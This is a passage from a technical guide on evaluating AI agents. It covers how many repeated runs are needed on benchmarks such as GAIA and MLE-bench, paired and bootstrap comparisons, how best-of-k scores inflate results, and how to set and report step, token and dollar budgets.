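The two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 above, which come from the normal distribution. Because Δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula for SWE-bench Verified with the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their 12 setups. The table below adds a column for 3-point gaps and two rows for GAIA to their results. The GAIA rows use standard deviations of 3.5 points, the larger of the two that Zhu and colleagues measured on the 103 text-only questions, and 2.0 points, the figure from the previous section for all 165 questions.

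| Benchmark | σ (points) | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, lowest | 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, median | 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest | 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GAIA, 165 questions | 2.0 | 63 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| GAIA, 103 questions | 3.5 | 193 | 49 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

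These are runs per agent, so a comparison needs twice as many in total.

The smallest entries are too low. The formula assumes that σ is known, but a researcher with two runs of each agent has to estimate it from those runs and use a *t* test, which has a much higher cutoff. With σ = 3.5 and a true gap of 10 points, a *t* test on two runs of each agent would detect the gap only about 36% of the time. For 80% power with a *t* test, the 22, 8 and 2 runs in the last row become 23, 9 and 4. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues found no clear departure from normality in 11 of their 12 setups, though ten runs per setup would reveal only a large departure.

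When the number of runs is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap those runs can reliably detect. With one run per system on GAIA, this gap is about 8 points if σ is 2.0 and 14 points if σ is 3.5. With three runs per system, the gaps are 4.6 and 8.0 points. Most gaps between neighbouring systems on agent leaderboards are smaller than that.

Published improvements are often small as well. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. The median was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap that size would take 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, would take 33 to 181 runs per method.

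σ has to come from somewhere, and a small pilot can easily underestimate it. Jarmak, in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), passes on a recommendation from reinforcement learning to use at least 20 pilot runs, which few GAIA teams could afford and almost no MLE-bench team could. Borrowing a published σ from a similar agent and adding a margin is a reasonable substitute. Jarmak also advises setting Δ to the smallest improvement that would change a decision. If a new scaffold doubles the cost per question and nobody would adopt it for less than 5 points, there is no reason to pay for the runs that would detect 2.

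Another approach is to choose enough runs to tell a whole group of agents apart. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the intraclass correlation to agent setups instead of questions to find the number of runs at which 80% of the variance in average scores comes from real differences between setups. That number is 4 × (variance within a setup) / (variance between setups). With a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.5 points, one run is enough if the setups' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Among top systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes 25 runs. So a protocol with enough runs to reliably separate strong agents from weak ones may have far too few to rank the top five.

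### Ten to twenty seeds on MLE-bench

The most thorough repeated runs on MLE-bench come from Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, which introduced the AIRA-dojo framework. They ran DeepSeek R1 agents 20 times on each MLE-bench Lite competition and OpenAI o3 agents 10 times. They later ran one o3 agent 20 times on each of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, which is up to 36,000 hours of agent time at 24 hours per run. They recommend at least 10 seeds per competition and preferably 20.

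The per-competition medal rates from that last experiment allow an estimate of run noise, which three-run entries don't. The agent won a medal every time in 5 competitions, never in 31, and in some runs but not others in 39. By the formulas above, a single run's medal rate has a run noise of 3.4 points on the full benchmark and 7.4 on Lite. These figures agree fairly well with the standard deviation of the 20 totals, which is 3.7 points on the full benchmark and 6.6 on Lite. Task sampling adds about 4 points on the full benchmark and nearly 8 on Lite.

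With these values, the power formula gives the following number of runs per agent:

| Benchmark | σ (points) | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, 75 competitions | 3.4 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| MLE-bench Lite, 22 competitions | 7.4 | 95 | 35 | 9 |

Other agents will have a different σ, especially if their medal rates are far from this one's 31.6%. As a rough guide, though, three seeds on Lite can establish only a very large difference between agents. Applying the σ of 3.4 to MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0, with three runs each, gives their gap a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as before. The gap is 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the 1.96 needed even if σ is treated as known.

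Toledo and colleagues resampled their own results with fewer seeds and found that several rankings of the same agents were plausible. In one of their comparisons on Lite, two agents used the same search method but different prompts for drafting, debugging and improving code. The new prompts scored 45.5% and the old ones 39.8%, with 20 seeds each. If the noise was similar to the o3 agent's, the standard error of that gap is 2.3 points, so the improvement is probably real. With three seeds each, the standard error would have been 6.0 points, and the worse prompts would have scored higher about one time in six.

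With a limited budget, Toledo and colleagues prefer running 22 competitions with 10 seeds each (220 attempts) to running 75 with 3 seeds each (225 attempts). This advice is debatable, because by their own data the 75 would give a more precise overall medal rate. Run noise would be 2.0 points instead of 2.3, and noise from task sampling would be about half as large. The smaller set is better for finding out which competitions an agent is good at, which is the reason they give. For a competition with even odds of a medal, the standard error of the estimated medal rate is 29 points with 3 seeds and 16 points with 10.

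Each additional run also narrows the confidence interval less than the one before. In reinforcement learning, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and settled on ten. Theory predicts this pattern. The 95% interval for a mean extends 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, so the two extra runs are well worth doing.

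### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents that take the same test face the same easy and hard tasks, but comparing only their overall scores doesn't account for this. A paired comparison calculates the difference between their scores on each task, then averages across tasks, so task difficulty largely cancels out.

The agent in the earlier example always gets 60 questions right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets the other 45 right half the time. A second agent that gets those 45 right 70% of the time, but is otherwise identical, would be 5.5 points better overall. With three runs each, run noise gives this gap a standard error of 1.6 points. If each agent had taken a different random set of 165 questions, task sampling would contribute a standard error of 4.7 points, for a combined standard error of 5.0, and the gap would be barely one standard error. When both agents take the same questions,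 task sampling contributes only 0.7 points, because they perform identically on 120 of them. The combined standard error is then 1.7 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors.

With a single run of each agent, a paired comparison (McNemar's test) depends only on the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't. If agent A alone solves 20 tasks and agent B alone solves 12, A leads by 8 tasks, with a standard error of √(20 + 12) = 5.7 tasks. A lead of 8 tasks is 4.8 points on GAIA's validation set, but only 1.4 standard errors.

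Evaluators usually average each agent's repeated runs on each task before comparing agents. Jarmak describes a five-task coding evaluation in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a 0-to-1 scale, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one task. Jarmak then ran both setups three times, averaged the repeats for each task and compared the five pairs of averages. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and both setups scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the large lead. Treating the 15 repeats as 15 separate pairs would have been a mistake, because three attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

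*RRSI* (2026) follows the same principle with a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the attempts at a task together. It then calculates the difference between the two agents' scores on those tasks. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

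The bootstrap works well over 165 questions but badly over three run totals. There are only 27 ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, and the 95% interval extends from the lowest observed run to the highest. If scores are symmetrically distributed, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Jarmak cites a reinforcement-learning experiment by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer in which a bootstrap test found nonexistent differences about 10% of the time, twice the usual target.

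Toledo and colleagues recommend a *stratified* bootstrap, which keeps the tasks fixed and resamples the seeds within each one. It is much more reliable because it pools information across tasks, but its intervals are still about 18% too narrow with 3 seeds, 5% with 10 and under 3% with 20. Because the tasks are fixed, the intervals also cover only run noise. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering design tasks, bootstraps three runs of one agent in two ways, one with the tasks fixed and one that resamples tasks as well as runs. With tasks fixed, the interval for the mean score is 0.305 to 0.326. Claims about engineering design in general should use the interval that also resamples tasks.

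Resampling the tasks from one run can't reveal something that affected the whole run. Jarmak cites Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who compared pairs of identical systems using one score from each and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of cases. Their tests had correctly detected differences between runs of the same method. This is the practical reason for repeating runs on different days, even when a paired test on one run looks convincing.

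Comparing many agents raises the chance of a false positive. If a new agent is no better or worse than ten rivals, and each comparison has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false difference is about 40% when the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.5%. This raises the number of runs needed by about 70%. For a 5-point gap on GAIA with σ = 3.5, each agent would need 14 runs instead of 8. Testing ten variants of one method and reporting the winner creates the same problem, even without a formal test. With σ = 3.5 and one run each, the best of ten equally good variants will score on average 5.4 points above their true level. Running the winner again and reporting only the new runs removes this bias.

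### Averages, best runs and majority votes

A table column headed "GAIA" or "medal rate" can contain different quantities. Some papers report the mean over runs, which estimates pass@1. Others report their best complete run, as the GAIA maintainers do for their own leaderboard entries (see the first section). The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations (σ) above the mean, so on GAIA it adds about 1.7 points if σ is 2.0 and 3.0 points if σ is 3.5.

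Taking the best attempt on each task separately inflates the score far more. The o3 agent from Toledo and colleagues won a medal in 31.6% of attempts, but over its 20 seeds it won at least one medal in 44 of the 75 competitions (58.7%). Some published results are selected this way. For example, *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports the best medal recorded for each MLE-bench Lite competition over a whole development campaign, during which the developers could see the grades and change the system. The paper states clearly that this isn't a pass@1 estimate. It also lists three "confirmations" per competition, but some of these just grade the same prediction file again, which shows only that the grader is consistent.

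A best-of-*k* score is the right measure when users can check their attempts, and *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows how to report it while limiting the effect of luck. Using 40 seeds of a program-search method, it averages the best score over all possible groups of *k* seeds, so the result doesn't depend on which *k* seeds came first. The choice of measure makes little difference for an agent whose results hardly vary. In *cua-speedrun*, for example, pass@1 was 87.2% and pass@5 was 88.0%.

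In a majority vote, the agent answers a question several times and submits the most common answer. Unlike best-of-*k*, this doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so it is a legitimate way to build an agent. If the agent is right 70% of the time on a question, a vote of three is right 78% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time, the vote lowers that to 22% when the wrong answers all agree, but raises it to 36% when they all differ and the agent breaks ties at random. Each vote uses three attempts, so any agent compared with it should get three times its usual budget, and measuring the voting agent's own run-to-run noise over three runs takes nine attempts per question. MLE-bench agents can't vote on a medal, but they can average the predictions of several models, which also produces a new system that uses more compute.

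Long runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and it is easy to miss when the missing results are counted as the agent's failures. Toledo and colleagues expect a machine to fail about once every 1,000 hours, and one pass over MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 hours, so one or two interruptions per pass would be normal. They regularly save each agent's state so that it can resume. According to a footnote from Chan and colleagues, several entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard, including LoongFlow, PiEvolve, Leeroo and Operand, have incomplete seeds that were filled in with failing scores.

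Padding is cautious because it can only lower the mean, but its effect on the SEM is less predictable. If an agent wins 42 medals in the 70 competitions it finishes, and the same five competitions are missing from each of three runs, its padded score is 56% instead of 60% and the SEM can still be zero. If one run of an otherwise steady 60% agent stops after 50 competitions with 30 medals, the three padded scores are 60%, 60% and 40%. The mean then falls to 53.3% and the SEM rises to 6.7 points.

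*RecurSciBench* takes the opposite approach and leaves out tasks without a valid run. This raises the score of an agent that crashes on the hardest tasks. A crash that the agent caused should count as a failure, because a user would get nothing from it. Attempts that a broken machine ended or that nobody started are best run again. If that isn't possible, the paper can report the lowest and highest possible scores. In the example with five missing competitions, the true score must lie between 42 and 47 medals out of 75 (56.0% to 62.7%), a wider range than the gap between MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0.

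## Fixing the tool budget: steps, calls, tokens or money

Researchers can set equal budgets for a majority-vote agent and its competitors in steps, tool calls, tokens or dollars. The choice matters because two agents with the same limit in one unit can differ several-fold in another.

| Limit on | Same ceiling for | Left free | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Turns of the agent's loop | Text per turn, often the number of helper agents | Agents that pack a lot into each turn |
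| Tool calls | Searches, page visits, code executions | Thinking between calls | Models that reason at length |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Price of the model, tool fees | Large models, short histories |
| Dollars | The bill | Everything else, at current prices | Cheap models, discounted text |

### Steps and tool calls

A step is one turn of the agent's loop, in which the model reads the history, chooses an action and gets the result. Gaia2, Meta's successor to GAIA, has 1,120 scenarios set on a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2, stops an agent after 200 steps. It also limits the model to 16,000 generated tokens per turn and fails any scenario that overflows the model's context window, because a step limit alone doesn't restrict the length of each step.

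Steps aren't the same size in every scaffold. In one, a step is a single search, while in another the model can write a short program that runs ten searches in one step. A step also counts the same whether a small model or a large one takes it. *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) weights each step on GAIA by the price of the model that took it, because its method lets a small model make the first tool call before a larger one takes over. With GPT-4o as the larger model, the average fell from 3.07 to 1.92 weighted steps, while the success rate rose from 29.1% to 34.0%.

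A limit on tool calls is closer to what GAIA tests, but agents vary a lot in how many calls they waste. *CARE-PO* (2026) trains agents to make fewer calls. On the *H. pylori* question from the first section, the untrained model found the trial with its first search and opened the right page with its second call. It then made at least 12 more calls, including seven repeat searches for the same trial identifier and three Python executions to find the right field in one response. A trained version answered after three calls. A cap of five calls would have stopped the untrained model even though it had already opened the right page.

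Fewer calls usually mean fewer tokens too, because the agent has to read whatever its tools return. On all 165 GAIA validation questions, the most economical version of a smaller CARE-PO model took 52% fewer turns than its base model, generated 45% fewer tokens and processed 67% less context. Context falls faster than turns because the model rereads the whole history on every turn. If the initial prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, then over *n* turns the model reads:

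total input = *nP* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

Doubling the step limit can more than triple the bill, because the agent resends the whole history on each turn. With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens per turn, ten turns take 65,000 input tokens and twenty take 230,000.

A tool-call limit still allows unlimited thinking between calls. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) prevents this by capping tool calls and output tokens separately.

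### Tokens and dollars

A token limit covers everything the model reads and writes, but most of the tokens are input. The agent in *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) used about 636,000 input tokens and 3,400 output tokens per Gaia2 scenario, so input made up 99.5% of the total. A cap on total tokens for such a task mainly penalises agents that keep long histories and hardly limits how much the model writes.

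Some researchers therefore weight the two kinds of token. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) counts each output token as three input tokens, to reflect how providers usually charge. For the Gaia2 agent above, output would still be only 1.6% of the weighted total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead limits only thinking tokens, which leaves out the prompt and the final answer. "A budget of 10,000 tokens" could mean any of these, so researchers have to state which tokens they count.

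The same token limit can allow very different costs, because token prices vary by model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The same number of input tokens therefore cost 150 times as much with Opus.

Dollars put models and tools on one scale. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the token bill to the number of calls to each tool multiplied by that tool's price. The token bill is harder to calculate than it looks, because providers charge a different rate for *cached* text, which the model has processed recently and doesn't need to process from scratch. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use this formula for each model call:

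*C* = (*I* − *R* − *W*)*p*ᵢ + *Rp*ᵣ + *Wp*𝓌 + *Op*ₒ

Here *I* is all input tokens, *R* is the part read from the cache, *W* is the part written to it, *O* is output tokens, and each *p* is the matching price. Agents reread their history repeatedly, so *R* can be most of the input. When Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs on HAL, Princeton's agent leaderboard, the cost of one coding run fell from the published $489.29 to $41.76, mainly because they handled the cache differently.

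Prices also change. By the time of the HAL paper, OpenAI's o3 cost 80% less than at its release, so a $1 limit bought five times as many tokens with no change to the agent. For this reason, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, recommend that people choosing a product compare costs in dollars, and that researchers studying what makes a model better use a measure such as compute. Papers can serve both groups by publishing token counts by type and the date of the prices.

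A benchmark can also combine several resources into one budget of credits. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deducts credits for tokens, local tests and elapsed seconds. *RSIGym* (2026) similarly charges research agents for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and shows them their balance. This suits machine-learning tasks like those in MLE-bench, where an agent has to choose between thinking more and training more. But the number of credits charged for each resource affects the ranking. An agent that tests constantly will do well if tests use few credits and tokens use many.

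### Six workflows under one step limit

A shared step limit can leave much of the tool budget unfixed, as the BenchAgent framework shows. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses BenchAgent to compare a single agent, called Core, with six *multi-agent workflows*, in which several copies of a model take different roles. In LLM-Debate, for example, the copies propose and criticise answers, while Jarvis plans a task and hands its parts to executors. All seven systems use the same version of GPT-4.1 and the same registry of tools. Each execution of the Core controller may take up to 15 manager steps, plus 10 steps by a helper that searches the web.

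The limit applies to each execution, and a workflow can start as many executions as its design requires. A debate with several participants gets a fresh allowance for each of them. Fu and colleagues describe token use as a result of the experiment and not as a quota, and it varied widely:

| System | Tokens per GAIA question | Tokens per task, ten other benchmarks | Accuracy, ten other benchmarks |
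|---|---|---|---|
| Core (single agent) | 460,000 | 23,700 | 76.65 ± 0.32% |
| EvoAgent | 1,574,000 | 30,000 | 79.70 ± 0.26% |
| ChatEval | 1,887,000 | 103,000 | 74.94 ± 0.96% |
| LLM-Debate | 415,000 | 33,000 | 74.69 ± 0.41% |
| Jarvis | 332,000 | 8,700 | 69.32 ± 0.29% |
| CAMEL | 469,000 | 7,700 | 68.59 ± 0.16% |
| AutoGen | 383,000 | 11,600 | 67.89 ± 0.54% |

The ± values are standard deviations over three runs. On GAIA, ChatEval used 5.7 times as many tokens as Jarvis, and in a separate comparison of 163 questions, it used more tokens on 162. It also scored lower, 38.2% against 46.7%, though each system had only one GAIA run.

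The accuracy figures come from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reading, reasoning, coding and following instructions, with 3,302 tasks per run. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy. ChatEval used 4.3 times as many tokens as Core and scored 1.7 points lower overall. It did much better than Core at following detailed instructions (85.3% against 63.1%) but much worse on AIME competition mathematics (4.4% against 48.9%).

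Some of ChatEval's extra tokens made its answers worse. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final one on 371 school mathematics problems from one run. The discussion after the first expert's answer turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6.

EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat Core by about three points in every run while using 27% more tokens. The extra tokens don't seem to explain this lead, and an equal token cap would probably leave much of it in place. EvoAgent's three largest gains were on BBH (general reasoning), HotpotQA and DROP (both question answering), and it used fewer tokens than Core on all three. On the MATH benchmark, it used three times as many tokens as Core and scored 4.9 points lower.

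The results are less conclusive for Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen, which scored 7 to 9 points below Core but used only a third to a half as many tokens. Nobody knows how they would score with as many tokens as Core. BenchAgent measures each workflow at whatever token use its design produces, which is useful to someone about to install one of them but doesn't show which workflow makes the best use of a given number of tokens.

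### Equal caps and unequal spending

Replacing the step limit with a token or dollar limit wouldn't make spending equal either, because a limit affects only the runs that reach it. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks in Salesforce software, tested agents with limits of $0.50 and $1.00 per task. Success rates rose with the limit, but some agents' average spending stayed far below it because many tasks needed only a few steps. If one agent usually stops early and another often reaches the limit, raising it will mainly help the second.

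How the harness enforces a cap can also affect the score. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to repair 136 faulty Python programs, four times each. With only a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, it repaired 73.5%. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, it repaired 53.5%, and the tokens used per successful repair fell from 13,720 to 1,179. The capped runs used 630 tokens on average, less than half the cap, but the cap still ended 253 of the 544 runs. Before each call, the harness estimated the input, added 512 tokens for the reply and refused the call if the total might exceed the cap. A harness that allowed that last call could produce a higher score under the same nominal cap.

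Nabi and colleagues also tested whether telling the agent its budget helps. Agents that knew the cap repaired 57.9% of the programs, while agents given an irrelevant sentence of the same length repaired 60.7%, a difference of −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). The irrelevant sentence raised the repair rate by 7.2 points over no sentence. Stronger models may plan better around a known limit, so this result might not hold on GAIA. But if a study tells only one of two agents its budget, the difference in prompts alone can change the score by several points.

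A model may not use all of the thinking budget it is given. Tran and Kiela found that when a single agent made one call to Gemini 2.5, the visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested budget. Multi-agent systems made several calls under the same total budget and produced more visible reasoning, so matching the requested budgets gave them an advantage. Papers should report the cap, actual usage and the share of runs that hit the cap.

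### Plotting score against spending

Another approach is to set no budget and report both accuracy and cost. HAL plots one against the other and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the line through the entries with the best accuracy for their cost. Kapoor and colleagues, who run HAL, also exclude from the frontier any entry that a mixture of two other agents would beat. Sending each question to one of two agents by coin toss gives, on average, a score and a cost halfway between theirs, so an entry below the line joining two agents is less accurate than a mixture of them at the same cost.

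These are the frontier entries on HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page in January 2026. Each is a single run with the HAL Generalist Agent scaffold. The last column shows the extra cost per extra correct answer, compared with the previous row.

| Model | Correct out of 165 | Cost of the run | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60 | $4.97 | – |
| o4-mini, high effort | 90 | $59.39 | $1.81 |
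| o4-mini, low effort | 96 | $73.26 | $2.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 106 | $122.49 | $4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4, high effort | 107 | $665.89 | $543.40 |

Opus ranks first by accuracy, but the table shows that it answered only one more question correctly than Sonnet and cost $543 more. The most expensive entry on the page cost $1,686 and got only 95 questions right.

Measuring tokens instead of dollars gives a different frontier because it leaves out the model's price. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier for only one, because it used tokens efficiently but each token was expensive. A price cut would change its position on the dollar plot but not on the token plot. HAL's website lets readers recalculate costs with new token prices.

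Run-to-run noise affects frontiers as much as rankings. Srinivasan and Menzies rebuilt the HAL frontiers for seven benchmarks and compared each entry with the next more expensive one, question by question. In 27 of 35 such steps, including seven of nine on GAIA, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a coding benchmark of 48 tasks, even a $171 run's 14.6-point lead over a $34 run was not significant. The cheaper agents may still be worse, but a single pass over so few tasks couldn't show whether spending more improved accuracy.

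Frontiers use one point per run. *ARE* gets a whole curve from the same data by using the cost of each scenario. For any budget *B*:

*S*(*B*) = number of scenarios the agent solved for less than *B*

If an agent solved three scenarios at costs of $0.05, $0.20 and $0.60, then *S* is 1 at a budget of $0.10, 2 at $0.25 and 3 at $1.00. The curve rises early if the agent solves many scenarios cheaply, and its final height is the ordinary score. All the curves in *ARE* flatten out, so beyond some point a larger budget added little for any model with that scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 with low reasoning effort ended at almost the same score (34.8% and 34.6%), but Sonnet cost about three times as much. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists scores and the number of runs but not costs, so readers can't make these comparisons there.

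*ARE* also suggests reporting success per dollar, but that ratio isn't enough by itself because it doesn't show how many questions an agent got right. On the GAIA figures above, DeepSeek V3 got 12 correct answers per dollar and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 0.9, but DeepSeek V3 missed 105 of the 165 questions.

Budget curves calculated after the runs predict well what would happen if the harness stopped the agent at *B* without warning and counted unfinished work as a failure. They may be too low if the harness prompts the agent for a best guess when the budget runs out, or if the agent knows its limit and plans for it. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, describes its curves as "retrospective completion profiles", not new runs under shorter budgets.

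### Complex agents against simple retries

*AI Agents That Matter* concludes that an improvement is evidence for an agent's design only if it exceeds what retries at the same cost would achieve. Suppose a new scaffold has the model plan and criticise its own work, using five calls to score ten points more than a single call to the same model. Five plain attempts would also beat one, provided that there is some way to pick a good answer. Even researchers who don't care about cost need to compare the scaffold with those retries, because without that comparison they can't tell a better idea from a larger number of attempts.

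The paper tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests that show whether an attempt has failed. The retry baseline called the model up to five times until its code passed. A "warming" baseline did the same while raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5, and an "escalation" baseline began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. The paper compared these baselines with three published agents: LDB, which debugs its code; LATS, which explores alternative solutions; and Reflexion, which reflects on its mistakes.

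No published agent was significantly more accurate than warming over five runs each. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. HumanEval is easy by current standards, and the paper says planning and reflection may help on harder problems. It also cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o with retries when both used the same amount of compute.

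*ChromaFlow* (2026) reports that a configuration with more error recovery scored lower on GAIA's Level 1 questions than a simpler one and had a higher estimated cost.

GAIA has no example tests, so an agent can't tell when to stop retrying, and the natural baseline is a majority vote over several answers. In BenchAgent, one ChatEval answer on GAIA used as many tokens as four answers from Core. A fair comparison would therefore set ChatEval against a majority vote over four Core answers, which the study doesn't include. On MLE-bench, the baseline can make several independent attempts and submit the one that scores best on data it has set aside.

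A comparison with "equal retries" also has to specify what is being held equal. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gives six trials per task to plain retry, Reflexion and two other methods that learn from failed attempts, over 2,220 paired cases. This shows whether remembering past failures helps per trial. But a method that writes notes between trials uses tokens that plain retry doesn't, so a small advantage could disappear if both had the same token budget.

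Retries also become less efficient as they go on, because the easy tasks are solved first and later retries go to the hard ones. If every task had the same chance of success, the average number of attempts per solved task would stay the same however many retries the agent had. In the earlier figures, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of coding tasks in R2E-Gym in one attempt and 52.9% within five. One attempt per task works out at 2.9 attempts per solved task, and retrying each failure up to four times raises that to about six. *The Retry Tax* (2026) examines this effect in the same records, which come from Bjarnason and colleagues, and in two other sets that include actual costs. A complex agent that looks expensive per solved task may therefore compare well with retries that reach the same score.

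### One cap for everyone, or each system's own budget

Researchers disagree about who should choose the budget. Supporters of a common cap argue that it isolates the method, since neither system can win by having a larger budget. Critics object that any particular cap suits some designs better than others. For example, a debate among five agents may need 50,000 tokens to produce a useful answer, so it would look worthless with a cap of 40,000 but might look excellent with 400,000.

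Developers of complete products prefer to choose their own budgets. This suits buyers, who will use the product with its normal settings. But if the product beats a rival, the result can't show whether it won because of its method or its budget.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win when thinking is limited. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a multi-agent system derives from *C*. Processing can lose information about *Y* but can't create it, so:

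*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of *C* can therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*. Real models don't read long contexts perfectly, so short, well-organised messages can still help, as Tran and Kiela point out. The argument is also weaker for GAIA than for their own tests, which used no search tools. When helper agents search the web, their messages can contain facts that were never in the main agent's context.

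Tran and Kiela's experiments show why agent designs should be compared at more than one token budget. With 100 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 29.0% accuracy and a chain of agents working in sequence averaged 36.4%, across four models and two sets of questions that require several facts each. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% and the chain 37.6%. Testing only the smaller budget would have made the chain look like the better design. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because that budget is too small for useful reasoning in either design, but they could see this only because they also tested larger budgets.

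This kind of experiment, called a *sweep*, runs every system at several caps. If one system is ahead at all of them, the choice of cap doesn't explain its lead. If the curves cross, a fair conclusion has to include the budget at which they cross. This also happens with current models. In *ScienceIDE*, OpenAI's Astra was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable early in the hour allowed per task, but Fable finished ahead, scoring 67.1% at $7.90 per task against Astra's 63.1% at $3.56.

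The caps in a sweep should be far enough apart to reveal such differences. Nabi and colleagues set theirs at one, two and four times the cost of a typical first attempt. They had to raise the lowest cap on one set of tasks because 24 of the 164 tasks couldn't start under it. The highest cap should be on the flat part of the curve, which can start later than it seems. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that most models gained little after about 50 tool calls on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new ones after 800.

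*AgentBalance* (2025) summarizes a budget sweep with two metrics. Performance-at-budget is the score at a chosen budget, estimated by drawing a straight line between the nearest tested points. The area under the curve averages performance over the whole range. Extending the range to higher budgets gives more weight to expensive agents that improve late, so papers should print the curve as well.

A sweep on GAIA is affordable for many groups. Running two systems three times at each of three caps would cost at most $2,200, based on the $122 per run listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the HAL table. The actual cost would be lower because the lower caps stop some runs early. A cheaper compromise is to calculate the curves from uncapped runs and then rerun both systems at one or two budgets near where the curves cross.

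Sweeps can't fully settle the disagreement, because a developer who knew the cap in advance might have built a different agent. A debate designed for 400,000 tokens will do badly at 40,000 if it still calls all five participants, but a version with two might do well. Researchers can allow for this by letting each team tune its system for every cap, using questions outside the test set, and giving all teams the same allowance for tuning. They then compare the best version each team could find at each budget.

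## Keeping the software the same across methods

Two methods with equal budgets can still run on different software, which may explain the difference in their scores. The *software stack* is everything underneath the method being tested. On GAIA and MLE-bench it has at least seven layers, most of which can change between runs even if the experimenter does nothing.

| Layer | How it can change unnoticed | How to pin or record it |
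|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The provider puts new weights behind the same name | Request a dated version and save the model name in each response |
| Inference provider | A routing service sends calls to different hosts | Choose one host and one numerical precision, and turn off fallbacks |
| Reasoning setting | "High" means different amounts of thinking at different companies | Record the token allowance, if there is one, and the reasoning tokens used |
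| Scaffold | An update alters a prompt, a retry rule or a default | Publish the exact code version and the full configuration |
| Tool versions | A library or search service updates | Save a list of exact library versions, and log search results with dates |
| Container image | A rebuild under the same name installs newer packages | Save the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents |
| Benchmark version | Maintainers repair tasks or graders | Record the release number and a digest for each task |

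A model's name may not identify the version used unless it includes a date. On OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard, one AIDE entry lists the model as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which identifies a single snapshot. The June 2025 entry for the agent ML-Master lists only "deepseek-r1". DeepSeek had released a second version of R1 in May, so readers can't tell which one the agent used.

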